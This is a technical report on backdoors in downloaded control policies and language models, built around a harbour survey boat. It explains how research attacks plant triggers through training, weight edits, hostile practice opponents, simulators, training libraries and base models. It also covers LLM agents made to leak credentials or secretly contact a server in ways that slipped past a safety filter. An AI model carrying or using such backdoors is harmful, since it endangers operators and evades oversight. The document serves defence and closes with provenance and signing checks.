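Since their January 2026 report, several demonstrations have suggested that backdoors in open-weight language models are cheap to make. In July, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted one for less than $100, using ten malicious training examples. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes another, which the security company ProjectDiscovery made with a small public model,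 a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, the model disclosed the project's credentials. Haryati and Zychlinski put the training cost at under $50.

These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but they are not evidence of real attacks. They also involve language models that can run commands on a computer, which lets a triggered model steal credentials. The boat policy can only set the rudder and throttle, so the danger would be a collision or a grounding. Altering a control policy is probably inexpensive too, because these policies are usually far smaller than language models and Vyas and colleagues needed only minutes of computing to alter one. An attacker targeting a particular harbour may find it harder to get the agency to choose the altered file than to make it.

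## Backdoors inside a downloaded policy

A downloaded policy may contain a backdoor because its maker trained the policy to have one, or because somebody edited the weights after an honest maker had finished. An edited policy has a clean original, which the harbour agency could in principle find and compare with its own copy, but there may be no clean version of a policy that learned its backdoor during training.

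### Training on normal and altered episodes

To train a backdoor into a policy, the attacker mixes normal episodes with altered ones, as TrojAI's evaluation team did in the lava room. The trigger appears only in the altered episodes, where the attacker rewards different behavior, often the opposite of what the user wants. Because the trigger is the only sign of which reward applies, the policy learns to change its behavior when the trigger appears. The attacker doesn't need to change the learning algorithm.

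Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, tried a simple version of this on six Atari games. They wanted the policy to take one particular action whenever a small grey square was on the screen. During training they added the square to a few screens and set the reward to +1 if the policy took that action and −1 otherwise. They altered about 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%), and the finished policies took the chosen action in 99–100% of states where the square appeared.

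In Breakout, with the square constantly on the screen, the backdoored policies lost a life after 20 to 26 steps on average, compared with 723 for a clean policy. Without the square, the backdoored policies lasted 621 to 741 steps and the clean one 613, so ordinary play did not reveal the backdoor.

Kiourti and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. A strong attacker trains the policy for somebody else, or publishes pretrained weights, and can change the observations, actions and rewards. A weak attacker can only tamper with the environment in which an honest person trains, and so cannot change the actions. Both succeeded, but the strong attacker is the relevant threat for anyone who downloads a finished policy. The researchers did not test policies with continuous outputs, such as a rudder angle, but thought the attack would probably work on them. *UNIDOOR* (2025) later extended backdoors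 to continuous tasks, including a swinging pendulum and a two-legged walker.

### SleeperNets and adversarial inception

A bonus of 1 is not always enough to make a harmful action worth more than a safe one. Suppose the boat's policy earns 1 point for every step on its survey line, and the attacker wants the trigger to make it turn hard to port, which will run the boat aground and end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on course is worth 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 points of future reward. Under TrojDRL's rule, the attacker would have to raise the bonus and the penalty from 1 to about 50 to make the turn worth more than staying on course.

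*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) uses small examples of this kind to prove that no fixed bonus works for every task. A large bonus can also spoil the policy's normal behaviour, because the policy may learn to take a slower route with more chances to collect the bonus.

In their own attack, the attacker waits until an episode has ended, then calculates each altered reward to cancel out the rewards that followed that step. The target action then looks best in a triggered state, however much harm it does later, and the value of normal states does not change. In six simulated tasks, including car racing, motorway merging and bitcoin trading, the attack success rate was 100% and the policies kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. A version of TrojDRL that did not change the agent's actions had a success rate of only 57% on motorway merging. On car racing, it left the policy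 with 27% of its normal return even without the trigger, which any buyer would notice.

The weakness of SleeperNets is that its altered rewards can be very large. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which undoes the attack, and a trainer could also look for outliers. In the game Qbert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL inserted rewards ranging from −5 to +6.

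Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rewards within their normal limits and falsified the record of the policy's actions instead. In the boat example, the attacker would find a step at which the boat held its course and did well, add the trigger to the recorded observation, and change the recorded action to "hard to port". The learning algorithm would then have false evidence that turning to port under the trigger leads to 99 points of future reward, plus a bonus of 1 that is within the normal limits.

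With the limits enforced, this attack succeeded 100% of the time in five of seven simulated tasks. It reached 93% in CAGE-2, a network-defence exercise in which the target action was to do nothing, and 62% in motorway merging. SleeperNets and TrojDRL never exceeded 6% in either of those two tasks. In CAGE-2, reducing the share of training data the attacker altered from 1% to 0.5% cut the success rate from 93% to 31%. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that motorway merging was hard to attack partly because it has no negative rewards and an episode ends at the first crash. If so, a task's design can offer some protection.

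These refinements matter less to the harbour agency because they help an attacker hide from whoever runs the training. A dishonest maker runs the training itself, so it can set any reward and switch off any clipping, and the checkpoint it sends the agency contains no record of either. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues warn that malicious trainers could use such attacks on their own agents, and they call for new ways to audit finished agents.

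### The Johns Hopkins and NIST experiments

TrojAI's evaluation team, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the US standards institute NIST, played the role of a dishonest model maker and trained clean and backdoored policies in four environments. In the three grid worlds, it ran ten copies of the environment in parallel, eight clean and two with the trigger. That triggered share is hundreds of times the share that TrojDRL altered, but someone who controls the training doesn't need to keep it small.

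One environment was the lava room described earlier, where the backdoored agent was supposed to walk into the lava. The team compared 119 clean policies with 119 backdoored ones, using two types of network.

In a harder version, ten lava squares were scattered at random, and the trigger was a cross of five of them. The agent had to enter one of the cross's squares. The team examined 42 clean policies and 37 backdoored versions of the two network types.

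The third environment tested memory. The agent saw an object in a small room, went down a corridor and had to pick the matching object at the far end. The trigger, a nine-square pattern of colours on the walls, made the agent pick the wrong object. With six colours, there are about ten million possible patterns. The team selected 24 clean and 24 backdoored policies that made no mistakes in its evaluation.

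In the last environment, a simulated three-wheeled car had to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks moved around it. The car sensed its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances using light. The trigger was two blocks that held fixed positions relative to the car, and it made the car drive to the red circle. The team trained 40 clean and 40 backdoored policies and reported all of them, including the failures.

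The table gives the results for these policies and then for a larger set of training runs. "Success with the trigger" means that the policy did what the attacker wanted.

| Environment | Backdoored policies: success at the normal task | Backdoored policies: success with the trigger | Clean policies: same result with the trigger | Runs that learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava room | 98–99% | 98% | not reported | 242 of 450 (54%) |
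| Scattered lava | 100% | 93% | 23–25% | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Coloured corridor | 100% | 100% | 2–5% | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Three-wheeled car | 98% | 98% | 3–4% | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

Clean policies scored 23–25% in the scattered lava even though they had no reason to enter the cross. This is probably mostly because the team counted normal behaviour as correct when the agent never saw the cross. If so, the 93% for backdoored policies also includes some runs in which the backdoor did nothing.

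The last column shows that a backdoor can be hard to train. The team counted a run as successful if the policy reached 95% on the triggered task. In the scattered lava, only 13% of backdoored runs did so, while all 496 clean runs learned the normal task. The team tried many triggers and settings without aiming for efficiency, so a more practised attacker might do better. Even at 13%, an attacker would need seven or eight runs on average to get one working backdoor, and could discard the rest. For a small policy, this would add at most days of computing.

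An attacker who does not check the result could also release a policy with a half-learned backdoor. In the scattered lava environment, 622 of the 741 backdoored runs reached 95% on the normal task, but only 99 had learned to respond reliably to the trigger. Someone who downloaded one of the other competent policies would occasionally see it behave inexplicably near a certain arrangement of lava.

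In the corridor, backdoored agents at first often picked the wrong object even when the trigger was absent, especially if the wall colours resembled the trigger. The team reduced these false activations by adding episodes in which a few of the colours differed from the trigger and the ordinary reward applied. Yang and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2019. False activations give a tester some chance of finding a backdoor by accident, but a careful attacker can remove many of them through training.

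### Triggers that need no tampering

Many published triggers require the attacker to interfere with a sensor. Those in *UNIDOOR* set one or two readings to fixed values, often the minimum or maximum of the range. *Angel or Demon* (2026) gives similar examples, such as making a simulated running robot register a speed of −5, and notes that other researchers have studied attacks on real sensors. To use such a trigger on the survey boat, an attacker would have to gain access to its instruments or feed them false signals.

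Two blocks placed near the three-wheeled car could trigger its backdoor. The trigger might be one block on each side, or one alongside and one behind, each half a unit away. The lidar measured real objects at their true distances, so an attacker who could move two objects could activate the backdoor without touching the car, its software or its data.

This is an in-distribution trigger. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning and hypothesized that such triggers would be harder to detect. This is plausible because a defender could try to catch triggers by looking for observations that do not belong in the environment, as *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* points out. That search could find a grey square in the corner of a screen, but it might miss two nearby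 objects that belong in the environment and are rare only in their exact arrangement.

For the harbour boat, the trigger could be two motor launches that keep level with it at a certain distance, one on either side. The boat's radar would pick them up and their radio broadcasts would confirm their positions, so everything in the log would be true. If the maker had reversed the part of the reward that keeps the boat clear of other vessels, the trigger would make the policy steer towards the nearest ship. The attacker would need two boats and a rough idea of the survey schedule, which many harbours publish as a warning to shipping.

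The attacker also has to choose a rare trigger. Launches pass a survey boat every day, and a trigger that appeared in ordinary traffic would soon reveal the backdoor. A trigger rare enough to avoid this is also unlikely to appear in the agency's tests.

The Johns Hopkins and NIST team was not sure that its trigger was fully in-distribution. Any single moment of it could happen by chance, but two wandering blocks would almost never stay in formation for long. This made no difference to the policies in the experiment, which had no memory and reacted to each moment separately, but it could matter for a policy that takes in several observations at once. In a harbour, vessels escort one another on purpose, so a formation lasting minutes is more natural there than in the simulation.

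Such triggers may be even easier to use in network defence, because an intruder produces part of what the defending agent observes. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion-detection system that ignores an attack if the traffic carries a hidden trigger. The CAGE-2 agent, which learned to do nothing when it received a signal, shows the same danger in reinforcement learning.

### Editing the weights of a finished policy

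Someone without access to the training can still add a backdoor to a finished policy. InfrectroRL, an attack by Vyas and colleagues, does this by editing the policy's weights and requires no training data.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons, small units that each add up their weighted inputs. InfrectroRL takes over one neuron in each layer to form a chain. The first neuron responds only to the trigger's area of the input, and switches on only when the values there are close to the trigger's. The later neurons then pass the signal along and strengthen it until it overrides every action except the attacker's. When the trigger is absent, the chain stays off and the rest of the network works as before, but without the few neurons in the chain.

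Vyas and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games, with 150 episodes for each evaluation.

| Game | Normal performance kept | Attack success rate | Drop in return with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 99.25% | 100% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.86% | 99% |
| Qbert | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Seaquest | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| Beam Rider | 94% | 100% | 76% |

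In five of the six games, these attack success rates equal or exceed those of the two attacks that Vyas and colleagues ran with full control of training. The exception is Pong, where one of the two, BadRL, reached 100%. The edited policies also got past two published defences. A buyer who knows how well the original played could notice the losses in Qbert and Seaquest. The harbour agency should therefore look for the maker's published scores and try to reproduce them. This comparison is useless if the only score the agency can find comes from the person who uploaded the altered copy.

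The attacker can't freely choose the trigger, because the method sets each of its values to the lowest or highest number the input allows to make the first neuron respond strongly. Such a trigger is easy to arrange on a video game screen, but for the boat it would require several readings to be at the ends of their ranges at once. Some such combinations occur naturally, for example when the radar finds nothing in certain directions, but many would require tampering with a sensor. An edited backdoor that reacts to two launches at a moderate distance would probably take more work than the published method.

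Vyas and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that the editing does little harm to normal performance. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)| \le 2 r_{max}\left[\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return with later rewards discounted, $\pi$ is the original policy, and $\pi_p$ is the same policy with the hijacked connections removed. The backdoored policy earns the same return as $\pi_p$ while the trigger is absent. The largest possible reward is $r_{max}$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $B$ measures how strong the removed connections were, and $\sigma$ measures how much random variation the policy adds to its actions. In this formula $\delta$ measures how far the two policies differ, at each step, in the situations they are likely to reach next, and does not denote a trigger. The possible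 loss is smaller when the original network relied less on the connections that the attacker took.

The guarantee can fail to limit the loss even when $\delta$ is small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. The first term is then 19,800 × $\delta$, which exceeds 100 once $\delta$ is above about 0.005. Above that value, the formula allows even the largest possible loss.

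The guarantee also assumes a network with one hidden layer, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and actions that follow a normal distribution. Vyas and colleagues say the result extends to more layers of the same kind, but they leave convolutional networks for future work. Policies that play from screen images usually have convolutional layers, so the guarantee probably does not cover the Atari experiments. A small boat policy that reads a list of numbers would fit the assumptions better. For both kinds of policy, the measured 85–100% is better evidence than the formula.

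### Policies trained to respect safety limits

An agency might choose a policy trained for safety, hoping to avoid some of this risk. In safe reinforcement learning, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward. A car might incur a cost whenever it enters a hazardous area. The policy is trained to maximize reward while keeping the total cost of an episode below a limit.

In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor for such policies, aimed at users who download a pretrained model and deploy or fine-tune it. The attacker first trains a careful policy that respects the limit and a reckless one that ignores it, then trains a third to imitate the reckless policy when the trigger is present and the careful one otherwise. The trigger was the placement of five vases in a simulated room, so here too the attacker would not need to tamper with the sensors.

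The team tested three simulated robots, three methods of safe training and five frequencies of triggered episodes, for a total of 45 combinations. The limit on cost was 25. In one of the clearest cases, a simple point-shaped robot had an average cost of 11.7 without the trigger and 45.3 with it. Its average reward rose from 15.5 to 24.0, because cutting through hazards is quicker than going round them, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement.

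Guo and colleagues counted a backdoor as effective if the trigger raised the average cost and took it over the limit. They counted it as stealthy if the cost stayed within the limit without the trigger and the reward was at least as high with it. Of the 45 combinations, 40 passed both tests. The count is generous, since one combination passed with an average cost of 25.25 with the trigger present.

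The costs also varied widely between episodes. In the clearest case the spread was 15.5 around an average of 11.7, so some episodes without the trigger must have gone well over the limit. Some policies without a backdoor did no better, including one that averaged 32.2 after safe training. If the harbour boat broke a safety limit now and then, the agency could not tell from that alone whether somebody had sabotaged it.

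A policy's weights contain no separate part that enforces safety limits, so a maker's statement that the policy "was trained with safety constraints" describes, at best, how it was trained. A speed limiter or collision alarm outside the policy would still work if the policy began to act dangerously.

### From simulations to a real boat

All these experiments ran in simulation. The Johns Hopkins and NIST team calls its environments toy problems and does not know whether a backdoor learned in a simulator would still work when the policy is moved to a real machine.

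The attack might not work on the survey boat. In the car experiment, the two blocks kept an exact distance, which no launch could do in a swell. An attacker could train the policy to accept a looser formation, but then ordinary traffic would set off the backdoor more often. Physical systems also react slowly. The boat's policy makes two decisions a second, and one bad rudder command hardly moves the boat. Even in Breakout, the trigger had to stay on the screen for about 24 steps before the player lost a life. On the boat, 24 decisions take 12 seconds, which might be long enough for an alarm to go off or a crew member to step in.

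There are also reasons to think the backdoor could survive the move to the water. A useful policy in a real harbour has to recognise nearby vessels through noise and spray, and a trigger made of nearby vessels relies on the same ability. If the normal behaviour survives, the backdoor probably has a fair chance too. Another concern is that the backdoor was easiest to train in the three-wheeled car environment, since that car has the most in common with a boat.

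The exact percentages are a poor guide to what would happen on the water, since they vary even for the same attack on the same game. Kiourti and colleagues reported that TrojDRL's policies took the chosen action at least 99% of the time. On Breakout, the SleeperNets team got 99.8% with its version of the attack, while Vyas and colleagues got 27%. Differences in the software, the training settings or the way of counting could all contribute. The choice of action also matters. Rathbun and colleagues found Breakout the easiest of their seven tasks to attack, probably because the player can often stand still for several steps without harm.

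An agency should assume that a competent maker could put a working backdoor into a small control policy, though it might not work every time. A success rate of one in three would look poor in a research paper, but it could be enough for an attacker with two launches, who could try again on every survey day.

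## Backdoors that enter through the agency's own training

Even if the harbour agency trains its model in-house, it may still download practice opponents, a simulator or a library of training algorithms. It might also start from a large base model instead of random weights. Researchers have planted backdoors through each of these downloads.

### A practice opponent that loses on purpose

The supply-chain backdoor attack (SCAB) by Liu and colleagues uses a downloaded policy as the training opponent for the victim's own policy. The opponent makes only legal moves and cannot read or change the victim's code, observations or rewards, so it affects the training only through how well it plays.

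Most of the time the hostile opponent tries to win, but occasionally it performs the trigger, such as standing still for four steps. A small extra network then infers the learning agent's actions in response from what the opponent can see. If they match the sequence the attacker wants, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist. This raises the learning agent's rewards, and the training algorithm credits the actions that came just before. After giving away a set amount of reward, the opponent returns to normal play.

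Once the agency deploys the trained policy, any opponent that knows the trigger can exploit it. Liu and colleagues tested this in three two-player Atari games. During training, a probability set to 3% controlled how often the opponent started the trigger. The table shows their results for PPO, a common training algorithm.

| Game | Type of network | Trigger success rate | Return without triggers | Return when triggers fill 30% of steps |
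|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Recurrent | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Boxing | Convolutional | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Surround | Recurrent | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| Surround | Convolutional | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Pong | Recurrent | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Pong | Convolutional | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |

The recurrent networks have a memory of earlier steps, while the convolutional ones see only the last ten frames. Liu and colleagues think this memory helps a network connect its response to the later reward, which would explain why the recurrent networks were easier to attack. The game also matters, because a boxer has to react to the other player all the time, but a Pong player can do well while mostly ignoring the opponent.

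The harbour boat is probably closer to Pong, because most of its reward comes from staying on the survey line, and another ship can't do much to raise that reward. A policy for dogfighting, or for defending a network against a simulated intruder, would be closer to Boxing.

Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their description of the attack as stealthy, which they base on normal-looking training curves. In Pong, the backdoored convolutional policy scored 15.3 against an honest opponent, compared with 18.9 for a clean policy. An agency with no clean policy for comparison might accept the lower score. A more patient attacker could avoid almost all of this drop by setting the trigger probability to 1%, which gave a normal score of 18.8 and a trigger that still worked 33.4% of the time.

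A teammate in training can plant a backdoor, just as an opponent can. In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, the hostile agent played on the victim's team and punished wrong responses by playing badly. The trigger success rate was 41.7%. Adding honest players is not a reliable defence. When the hostile agent played for the other team and honest agents filled the remaining places, the rate was 42.1%. In tests, later practice against honest opponents removed only part of the backdoor.

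In this attack, the hostile opponent must keep a running total of the reward it has given away and switch between several behaviours, which Liu and colleagues say goes slightly beyond what a plain neural network can do. The download would therefore have to include code. An agency that accepts only weights, and loads them into its own definition of the network, would block the attack in its published form.

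This protection may not last, because the team lists hiding these features in the network's architecture as future work. A recurrent network might also learn to do the counting and switching itself, so networks without memory are safer as practice opponents.

### A simulator that sometimes ignores the agent

Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, and the user's own code computes the reward. TrojDRL, SleeperNets and adversarial inception all have to see or change the agent's rewards, so the developer of such a simulator could not use them. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Daze, an attack that works without seeing or changing the rewards.

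Daze relies on the fact that acting at random is a bad idea in almost every task. For any state $s$, there is at least one action $a$ for which

$$Q_\pi(s,a) \ge \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\left[Q_\pi(s,a')\right]$$

Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The right-hand side averages over actions drawn at random from the set of available actions, $A$. A simulator's developer can therefore punish an agent by having the simulator replace its actions with random ones, even without knowing the task.

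The hostile simulator shows the trigger on a small share of steps. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator discards that action and continues from the same state. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's commands with random ones for several steps.

In the earlier example, the boat's policy earns 1 point for every step on its survey line, and the attacker wants a hard turn to port. When the trigger appears and the policy orders the turn, the simulated boat stays on the line instead of turning and keeps earning points. If the policy tries to hold its course, the simulator steers at random for, say, eight steps, and the boat loses several points while it wanders off the line and comes back. Ordering the turn is therefore the best response in training. On the water, the same order would run the boat aground, but nothing in the simulator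 shows this.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random behaviour is never part of the best strategy for a task, every optimal policy in the hostile simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears. Such a policy is also optimal in the unmodified task, so its normal performance does not reveal the backdoor. Training rarely finds an optimal policy, so the experiments are better evidence of what would happen in practice.

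On three simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a widely used robotics simulator, Daze had success rates of 92–99% with the trigger in 1% of steps. The backdoored policies' normal returns stayed close to those of clean policies. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets that the team adapted for these tasks never exceeded 66%, even though they could change rewards. On four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, Daze reached 98–100%.

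In the MuJoCo tests, however, the team marked the trigger with an extra number added to the observation. Those results show that the punishment works, but they don't show how well an agent would learn a trigger made of realistic objects.

The team's robot experiments are more informative on that point. They also bear on whether a backdoor learned in simulation would work on a real machine, a question the Johns Hopkins and NIST team had left open. In one experiment, a wheeled robot had to wait for another to pass before crossing an intersection. In the other, a larger robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. Both policies used depth cameras, and the trigger was a plus-shaped object in the camera's view.

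In simulation, the trigger worked 92–93% of the time. In the real rooms, the researchers cut the plus shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling. With the foam in view, the first robot drove into the other one, while the second turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

Rathbun and colleagues believe they are the first to trigger a reinforcement learning backdoor on real robots. They do not report a success rate for the physical runs, and they built the real and simulated rooms to look nearly identical, whereas a harbour differs much more from its simulation. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that a backdoor would stop working when a model is moved from the simulator to the boat.

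An agency might not notice the attack because legitimate simulators often add sensor noise and disturb the agent's actions during training to help the policy cope with real conditions. This practice is called domain randomisation, and a hostile developer could hide both the trigger and the random steering among its settings. Training may also run thousands of simulated copies at once, which would produce too much data to inspect by hand.

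According to Rathbun and colleagues, no existing defence applies directly to Daze. General defences against backdoors need data from a clean environment, which the agency lacks if its only simulator is hostile. Testing the finished policy in the same simulator is also likely to miss the backdoor, because even if the trigger appears during a test, the simulator discards the harmful action and the episode ends with a good score.

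### A training library that changes the records

While a policy trains, the library stores its recent observations, actions and rewards in a component called a rollout buffer, and the algorithm uses these records to adjust the weights. In TrojanentRL, an attack by Vyas and colleagues, a corrupted buffer inserts a trigger into a few of the observations and changes the corresponding rewards to favour the attacker's action. The buffer altered 0.020–0.025% of 80 million steps, or 16,000 to 20,000 steps.

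The library puts the backdoor into the policy's weights during training, so replacing the policy does not remove the source. An agency that noticed strange behaviour might discard the policy and train a new one from scratch with a different architecture. The new policy would still learn the same backdoor if the agency used the same library.

Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats every defence based on retraining or fine-tuning. This follows from their assumption that the defender keeps using the corrupted library. They did not test it, and ran published defences only against their other attack, InfrectroRL. If the agency finds and removes the bad component, retraining from scratch should work.

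The results varied a lot between games:

| Game | Attack success rate | Drop in return with the trigger | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 29.9% | 41% | 98% |
| Qbert | 31.3% | 71% | 90% |
| Space Invaders | 23.5% | 78% | 98% |
| Seaquest | 96.7% | 99% | 76% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 92% | 91% |

When Vyas and colleagues ran TrojDRL, which assumes the attacker controls the whole training process, it also had a success rate of only 27–33% in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. The uneven results therefore probably come from the games, or from the way both attacks change rewards, rather than from hiding the attack in a library.

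Seaquest is the only game in which the corrupted buffer clearly hurt normal play. Even there, an agency whose policy reached 76% of the expected score would more likely blame its own settings than suspect the library.

This attack may be harder to aim at a particular agency than the table suggests. In these experiments, the buffer's trigger was a patch of white pixels in the corner of a game screen. Somebody who corrupts a public library does not know what each user's observations look like, and a white patch cannot be added to observations made up of positions, speeds and radar ranges. The attacker would need either a trigger that fits many kinds of observation, such as an extreme value, or some knowledge of the boat's sensors.

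### A base model that already has a backdoor

Evidence so far from robot models and language models suggests that fine-tuning often fails to remove backdoors hidden in a model's weights, even though it changes those weights.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Users typically download such a model and fine-tune it for their own robot. The researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They then trained a backdoor into only the stable parts, using everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers.

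After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoored model completed 92–98% of tasks in four simulated test sets without the trigger, but only 0–5.4% with the trigger in the scene. On a real robot arm, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for an earlier attack whose location in the model was chosen less carefully. This rate measures how much the robot's performance drops, not whether the robot made a particular movement the attacker chose.

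The order and type of training also matter. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three language models that work as programming agents, so that a certain comment in a code file made them send a file of passwords to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models as an honest developer would, first on examples of good work and then with reinforcement learning.

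Training on good examples cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8% in the small model, 20% in the medium model and 7% in the large model. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the researchers prepared the medium model's backdoor in advance to survive training, it still worked in 74% of cases after training on good examples and 76% after reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points mean little.

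Harmless reinforcement learning can also make a backdoor much stronger. Lai, Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) with two small language models, the open-weight Qwen3-8B and the commercial Claude Haiku 4.5. In an early stage of training, they included a few bad examples in which the model sent the user's question to an outside server and used the reply in its answer. After that stage, the models contacted the server in only 0–0.2% of cases, which an ordinary test could easily miss.

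The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with clean questions and an untampered reward for correct answers. The attacker's server always returned the right answer, so training rewarded the model's rare contacts with the server and made them more common. Qwen3-8B did not contact the server during the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so almost every time. Across the experiments, the contact rate rose to 40–98% on training questions and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones.

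In one run, the developer would have seen accuracy rise from 44% to 97%, which looked like a success. The share of questions sent to the server rose from 2% to 97% in the same run. A standard safety filter checked 409 responses from the Claude Haiku 4.5 run, flagged 13, and caught none of the contacts with the server. An automated auditor did little better, since only 1 of its 22 flags was correct.

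The attack works only if the training environment allows outbound network access, the server stays online, and the early training examples resemble the later ones. When the researchers planted the behaviour more weakly, reinforcement learning did not strengthen it.

The hidden behaviour must also raise the score. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress behaviour that lowers the reward, and they do not expect it to strengthen behaviour unrelated to the reward. This may be why Zhan and colleagues saw so little change, since sending away a password file does not help fix a bug.

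The boat policy cannot contact a server, and Lai and colleagues did not test control policies, but the same thing could happen if a dangerous shortcut earned more reward. In the *PNAct* experiments, a robot earned more reward when the trigger made it cut through hazards. If an agency fine-tuned such a policy on reward alone, and the trigger sometimes appeared during training, the backdoor might grow stronger.

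Bad examples can also arrive separately from the base model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a paper on the supply chain for AI agents, notes that developers may get recordings of agents at work from outside vendors or public repositories. An agency that fine-tunes on such recordings should check their provenance, as it would for any other download.

### What to check before and during training

When the agency downloads a practice opponent, it should accept only the weights. It can then run the opponent against a simple scripted player and look for moments when a winning opponent suddenly starts playing badly. In Pong, Liu and colleagues found that agents learned a repeated action as the hidden response 62–67% of the time, but mixed sequences only 22–24% of the time. The scripted player should therefore start by holding each action for several steps. If the agency has time, it can also train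 a second policy against opponents it made itself and compare it with the policy trained against the downloaded opponent.

The most important condition for a simulator is access to its source code. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, but warn that inspection is not infallible. It would also help to record every command the policy sends and every command the simulator carries out. The two records should match when domain randomisation is switched off. Daze's trigger appeared in 0.3–1% of steps, so a test of 10,000 steps should contain dozens of chances to catch a mismatch.

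A careful attacker could make the simulator misbehave only when randomisation is on. The agency can make this harder by writing its own randomisation code outside the simulator. It can also replay the real boat's recorded commands in the simulator and check whether the simulated boat moves in roughly the same way.

The agency should use fixed versions of training libraries from a known source and have someone read the code that stores and changes the training records. It can also save the observations and rewards as they leave the simulator and its own reward code, then compare them with what the buffer passes to the algorithm. TrojanentRL altered about one record in 4,000 to 5,000, so a spot check of a few hundred would probably miss the changes. A script can easily compare every record, as long as it allows for any scaling the library does on purpose.

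The agency should test a base model again after the last round of training. Lai and colleagues' models would have passed tests before training, but those results would not have shown how the models behaved afterwards. The training machines should have no outbound network access unless the task requires it. If the model can use tools, the agency should log every use and investigate any sudden jump in the score. For a policy as small as the boat's, the agency can avoid the problem altogether by starting from random weights.

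If the harbour agency has time for only one of these reviews, it should probably choose the simulator. It can make its own practice ships and do without a base model, but it needs the simulator both to train the policy and to test it.

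## Checking who made a model and whether it was changed

Testing is of little use to the harbour agency if the file it tested isn't the one its supplier published, or isn't the one installed on the boat. Microsoft and NVIDIA address this in a joint paper on open-weight models, which Scovetta introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026). According to Markovic, the paper advises organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", because testing cannot establish what a file is. If a model comes without a signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk.

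### The checks in order

For the boat policy, the agency could work through seven steps:

1. Identify the publisher, and confirm the exact account name outside the hub.
2. Pin an exact version. Download by commit identifier, a string of characters that refers to one fixed state of the hub page.
3. Compare hashes. Compute the hash of every file and compare it with a value that the maker has published somewhere other than the download page.
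4. Verify the signature against the maker identified in the first step.
5. Read the record of how the maker produced the model, including the starting weights, the simulator, the reward and the training libraries.
6. Store an approved copy on the agency's own systems, with its hash and the agency's own signature. From then on, nobody installs the policy from the hub.
7. Verify the copy again whenever a machine loads it.

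Hashing and signature checks read a file's bytes without running any code in it, so the agency can do them on a connected computer before moving the file to the isolated machine. Using a connected computer also helps because, as Kliukovkin notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), verifying some signatures requires access to public online services, and isolated systems have to use ordinary keys or certificates instead.

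The isolated machine then saves the weights in a safer format. The new file has a different hash, so the maker's signature doesn't cover it. Before approving the new file, the agency should load both files on that machine and confirm that every weight is the same.

### How signing a model works

A model often consists of several files, and an attacker might change only one of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing the whole set. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025).

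The signing program computes a hash for each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with the maker's private key and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. A recipient's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

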